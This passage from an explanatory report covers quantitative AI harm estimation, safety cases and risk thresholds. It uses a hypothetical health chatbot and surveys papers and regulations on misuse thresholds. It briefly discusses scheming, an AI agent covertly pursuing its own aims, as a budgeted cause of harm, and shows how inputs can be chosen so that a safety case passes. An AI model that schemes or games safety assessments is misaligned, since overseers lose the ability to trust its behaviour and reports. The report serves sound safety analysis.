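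A few hospitals could do this by asking every patient who arrives late with a heart attack or stroke about chatbots, and checking the conversations if the patient agrees. If they found that ordinary reporting catches half of the cases, the true total would be about 200, which is below the predicted range. At least one rate in the chain would then be too high, and counts from the middle of the chain could show which one. If a sample of conversations confirmed the 5% error rate, but follow-up calls showed that users act on 2% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the estimate would fall to 200 without any change in the chance of injury.

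A mismatch can also come from using the wrong baseline. The hospitals might correctly trace all 2,000 injuries to the chatbot even though serious injuries in the population fell by 500. This is possible because the first figure measures gross harm and the second measures net harm. Medical researchers have often compared such figures as if they measured the same thing.

Agreement between estimates is convincing only if the estimates rely on separate evidence. Makary and Daniel noted that an earlier analysis by James had put deaths associated with medical error at 210,000 to 400,000 a year. That range gives their own figure little independent support because, as Shojania and Dixon-Woods point out, the two analyses used mostly the same studies, including the one with nine deaths.

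## Use in safety cases and risk thresholds

Before anyone can count the injuries an AI system causes, its developers have to decide whether to release it. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, companies support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An estimate of expected harm can be part of that argument if someone has set a risk threshold, the level of harm above which the deployment would be unacceptable.

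### Claim, argument, evidence and conditions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results or records of use. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, often by breaking the claim into smaller ones. The case holds only under stated operating conditions, such as the system's version, users and purpose.

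"The chatbot is safe" is too vague to be a useful claim. For the invented health chatbot, a better one would be:

> Over the next 12 months, with at most 10 million users who ask an average of two urgent questions each, the expected number of serious injuries from the chatbot's wrong answers is below 1,200.

In the earlier example, the threshold of 1,200 is the number of serious injuries that the same people would suffer if they all rang a nurse instead. Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems often have to be "no worse than baseline" because there is no agreed right answer to test them against, and that many of the baselines were never formally certified. If the developer used people deciding alone as the baseline, the threshold would rise to 2,500.

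### A safety case for the health chatbot

The original chatbot would fail, because its expected number of injuries was about 3,400. Suppose the developer releases the version with a 3% error rate and also offers a nurse's call to everyone who asks an urgent question, which prevents half of the remaining injuries. The middle estimate is then

10,000,000 × 2 × 3% × 20% × 1% × 50% = 600

With the same uncertainty about the inputs as before, the mean is about 1,000, which is below the threshold. The argument depends on seven premises.

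| Premise | Evidence it needs | Change that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| There are at most 10 million users, with two urgent questions each | Account records and a sample of conversations | Growth beyond 11.8 million users |
| 3% of urgent answers are wrong | A random sample of real answers, graded by doctors | A new model or language, or an error rate above 3.5% |
| Users act on 20% of wrong answers | Follow-up calls to users who received one | A redesign that makes people trust the chatbot more |
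| 1% of those actions cause a serious injury | Users' medical records | A hospital giving the chatbot to patients it has just sent home |
| The nurses prevent half of the injuries | A randomised trial | Long queues, or no nurses at night |
| The chatbot injures people only through wrong answers | A search for other causes, such as correct answers that people misread | An injury with a cause that nobody had listed |
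| Errors in the inputs are unrelated | Studies that measure several inputs in the same users | Signs that the inputs are too low together |

Reaching either limit alone, 11.8 million users or 3.5%, would raise the expected number of injuries to about 1,200. The last premise is just as important, because a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of uncertain inputs would raise the expected number to about 1,900 and make the claim false.

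A benchmark result can help support only one of these premises, the error rate, and only after reweighting. It can't show that the list of causes is complete. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they studied (81%) test for risks that the designers had already defined, and only two test for entirely unforeseen ones.

An expected number below the threshold also does not mean the developer can be confident of staying below it. The 95% range here is about 80 to 4,500 injuries, and there is a 25% chance the true figure is above 1,200. If a regulator demanded 95% confidence, the developer could claim only that the figure is below 3,200. The chatbot meets the threshold on its expected number but not at 95% confidence, so a safety case has to state which standard it uses.

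Doubts about separate premises add up too. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the seven premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven hold is only 70%. To be 95% sure that all seven hold, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation can still support confident claims. That seems right when the doubt is about the value of an input, but not when the model may be missing a cause of injury.

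*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends matching the rigour of a safety case to the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and how controllable it is, as carmakers do. A chatbot that tells 10 million people whether to call an ambulance rates high on severity and exposure. Controllability depends on the setting, because a doctor is much more likely to catch a wrong answer than a frightened person who is alone.

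### Thresholds that look a month ahead

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a template for an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Their main claim is that the assistant does not increase the risk above a threshold, T, which could be a number of expected deaths a year or an amount of financial damage. They do not give T a value. Three smaller claims support the main one:

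- The assistant adds to the risk only by helping inexperienced people along one named path to harm.
- On that path, the added risk stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows certain policies.
- The safeguards will remain in place and keep working.

The policies forbid release if the estimated risk is above T. After release, the developer must keep estimating the risk and act before it reaches T. Clymer and colleagues assume that fixing a problem takes up to a month, so the developer has to show that risk will still be below T a month from now, even in a bad case. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, but the principle is sound, because a developer who waits until the estimate passes T will stay above it until the problem is fixed.

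### A risk budget

A threshold can also limit the *probability* of serious harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case of this kind. In it, an imaginary company makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products that the agent helped to write.

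Barrett and colleagues divide the 1 in 10,000 among possible causes, much as a household divides a budget.

| Cause | Limit over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims of its own | 1 in 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 10,000** |

Adding the chances of each cause in the budget is safer than multiplying the probabilities in the harm chain. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events tend to occur together. The sum therefore remains an upper limit on the total risk even if the causes are not independent, as long as the budget includes all of them.

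The draft has gaps, some of which Barrett and colleagues list themselves. The figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation. They also split scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm that the agent does directly to the company's own systems, but they allow the robots' code the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct harm. Tests could hardly verify a limit of 1 in 40,000 anyway, because by the rule of three that would take about 120,000 three-month deployments without any harm. The case supports only funding more work, not using the agent.

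A limit for each company can also look stricter than it is. If 10,000 companies used the same agent and each only just met the limit, one of them would cause unacceptable harm every three months on average. Under such a limit, an accident that kills one person also counts the same as one that kills a thousand. A limit on expected harm across all users avoids both problems.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks

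AI companies set their own thresholds, and these are hard to compare. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposed expressing those for misuse as expected harm. For each type of attack, the calculation multiplies the number of attempts a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). It does this once with AI and once without, and takes the difference:

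extra harm = s × Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

The multiplier s depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a public API, through which any customer's software can use the model, and lower if only approved customers have access. It can be higher if anyone can download the model, because people can then copy it and remove its safeguards.

The paper applies this to cyberattacks that use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Its central estimate is that public access to such a model would cause $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. The table shows how that figure changes with two of the assumptions.

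| Assumption | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate, with $500 billion of cybercrime a year without AI | $67.9 billion |
| $100 billion of cybercrime without AI | $13.6 billion |
| $1 trillion of cybercrime without AI | $135.8 billion |
| AI defences stop 75% of the extra harm from simpler attacks, such as phishing | $30.7 billion |
| AI defences stop all of it | $18.3 billion |

Every row is far above the $1 billion that the paper uses as a reference point, so its conclusion about public access is fairly robust to these two assumptions. Its conclusions about restricted access are much weaker. Restrictions would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the extra harm down to $1 billion, and the paper's values of s are unsourced guesses. The researchers also adjusted the inputs for each type of attack to add up to $500 billion, so those inputs are not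 independent evidence, and they used single numbers instead of ranges.

The proposed trigger for stricter safeguards is whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which does not depend on any of these dollar figures. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, the proposal requires the lower confidence limit on the completion rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson method it specifies, a single success in any number of runs is enough to put the limit above zero. Requiring a lower limit of at least 1% would solve this, since one success in ten runs gives a lower limit of 0.25% and two give 2.5%.

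### No number for biological weapons

The same paper tried to set a threshold for biological attacks and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Unlike cyberattacks, sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the typical harm. Existing tests of AI models can't fill the gap. A test would need to cover the whole process, have been validated by several organisations and still be hard enough to distinguish between current models, and no existing test meets all three conditions.

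The paper describes a possible future threshold that would apply when AI at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, according to the 90th percentile of a simulation. This ratio is easier to estimate than a death toll because it doesn't require the number of attempts or the harm from each. It still requires experts' estimates for the hardest stages of an attack, and those estimates do not yet exist in a form that companies could share.

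Declining to give a number was right, because an analyst could choose values for the three unobservable inputs that put the expected harm on either side of almost any threshold. The chance of injury from the chatbot, h, is also very uncertain, but a study of patients could measure it within a few years.

### What laws and companies require

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models are expected to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or words. According to Murray and colleagues, these risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation, so they do not include ordinary bad medical advice.

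California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risk, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* summarises as the risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The paper notes that SB 53 counts the harm from a single incident, whereas the paper's estimates add up a year of mostly small attacks. The health chatbot could therefore injure 1,000 people a year, one at a time, without meeting the definition. SB 53 also penalises a developer only for breaking its own safety framework, not for exceeding a common limit.

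OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses "systemic" to cover both the European and the Californian categories, so one process can serve both. Companies' own thresholds rarely include a number. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without specifying how much harm is severe, and OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do.

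Safety cases are becoming more common. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

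A comparison with aviation shows how far AI is from that standard. US regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. At one injury per billion urgent questions, the chatbot would injure someone about once in 50 years, whereas the safety case above allows 1,200 injuries a year.

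### Is safety a matter of probability?

Some researchers think this approach rests on a mistaken premise. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that people mistake a model's reliability for safety. It draws on system safety, a branch of engineering pioneered by Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a property of a whole system. Dobbe's earlier chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes people and institutions in that system as well as software. On this view, a failure probability suits a component such as a valve, which either works or doesn't, but not harm that arises from how people, software and organisations interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise holds that the goal should be to eliminate losses in every foreseen situation, not to keep them below a tolerable probability.

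Suppose a health service dismisses half of its nurses because the chatbot now handles routine questions. A man with chest pain asks the chatbot what to do. It correctly tells him to ring a nurse, and he waits 40 minutes for someone to answer. The harm chain excludes any harm from this delay, including his death, because the chatbot gave no wrong answer.

This objection is convincing against a safety case that relies on error rates alone, but less convincing against estimating harm, because a trial that compared regions with and without the chatbot would include the man's death, whatever caused it. Eliminating losses in every foreseen situation is also a difficult goal for a product that accepts any text a person can type, and *Unsafe at any AUC* acknowledges that claims to have met it depend on the assumptions behind the analysis. Engineers who can't remove every hazard at once still need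 to know which ones hurt the most people.

The disagreement is partly about how to respond to missing evidence. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, found that AI often lacks the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. Dobbe takes this as a sign that AI safety needs a different framing, while Murray and colleagues are trying to produce the estimates. A developer could do some of both, first removing the hazards it understands (for instance, by showing the emergency number beside every urgent answer) and then estimating the harm that remains.

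Murray and colleagues regard safety cases and risk models as different but complementary. A risk model traces events from a cause to an injury and is meant to cover every important scenario. A safety case starts from the conclusion that the developer wants to support, so it may cover only the scenarios relevant to that argument. For example, a developer could write a persuasive case about heart attacks that never mentions overdoses. The two work well together if the risk model comes first, because the safety case can then cite it as evidence that the developer has identified the main hazards and estimated their risks. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

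### Inputs chosen to pass

A developer who wants to release a product has a motive to choose favourable inputs. If the nurses prevent only a third of the chatbot's injuries instead of half, the expected number of injuries is about 1,350 and the claim fails. Any one of three small changes would make the claim hold again.

| Choice | Result | Below 1,200? |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1,350 | No |
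| Users act on 17% of wrong answers instead of 20% | 1,150 | Yes |
| h is uncertain by a factor of two instead of five | 1,030 | Yes |
| The developer reports the median instead of the mean | 800 | Yes |

None of these changes would look suspicious on its own. Experiments have found that people follow between about 9% and 66% of wrong advice, so nobody could prove that a figure of 17% was wrong.

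The developer could reduce the temptation by publishing the inputs and the threshold before calculating the result, and by stating how much each input would have to change for the claim to fail. Outside reviewers can also help. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would assess its models from the inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These organisations examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but checking a harm estimate for a health chatbot would also require epidemiologists with access to medical records.

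### Averages that hide a catastrophe

Three very different systems can have the same expected harm.

| System | Pattern of injuries | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 every year | 1,000 |
| B | A 5% chance each year of 20,000 | 1,000 |
| C | A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 1 million | 1,000 |

All three are below the threshold of 1,200, but most people would probably consider C the worst, since hospitals could not cope with a million injuries at once. A second rule might require the chance of more than 10,000 injuries in a year to be below 1%. That would exclude B but still allow C. Excluding C would require a stricter limit for larger disasters, such as a chance below 1 in 10,000 of more than 500,000 injuries. Some regulators of dams and chemical plants use limits like this, which become stricter as the possible death toll rises.

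These limits are much harder to check than an average. System C has a 99% chance of going ten years without injuring anyone, so its record can't provide the evidence that it meets the stricter limit. That evidence would have to come from its design, such as a rule that every update reaches 1% of users first.

### When to reopen the case

A traditional safety case can remain valid until someone changes the design. AI systems change more often, and not always with their owner's knowledge. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. A safety case for AI therefore needs triggers, measurable changes that oblige the developer to look at the argument again. The health chatbot might have four:

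- **A new version.** In the draft case by Barrett and colleagues, any change to the agent's model, surrounding software or permissions means that the company must revalidate it before it can add code to the product again. The chatbot's developer could send all urgent questions to nurses until doctors have graded a sample of the new version's answers.
- **Growth.** If the number of users rises by 5% a month, it will pass 11.8 million in about three and a half months. If hiring more nurses takes a month, the developer has to start at about 11.2 million.
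- **A higher error rate.** Grading about 7,600 urgent answers a month would give an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 3% to 3.5%. A rise to 6% would take only about 260.
- **More recorded injuries.** If hospitals trace 5% of cases to the chatbot, they should report about 50 a year. A count of 80 would imply 1,600 injuries, unless hospitals had become better at recognising them.

Sensitive triggers also produce false alarms. If a monthly test of the error rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of years will have at least one, even if the chatbot never gets worse. Closing the service each time would harm people who rely on it, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether. A reasonable compromise is to take a larger sample after the first alarm and restrict the chatbot only if that sample confirms the rise. A sudden jump in the error rate to 6% would justify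 restricting it at once.
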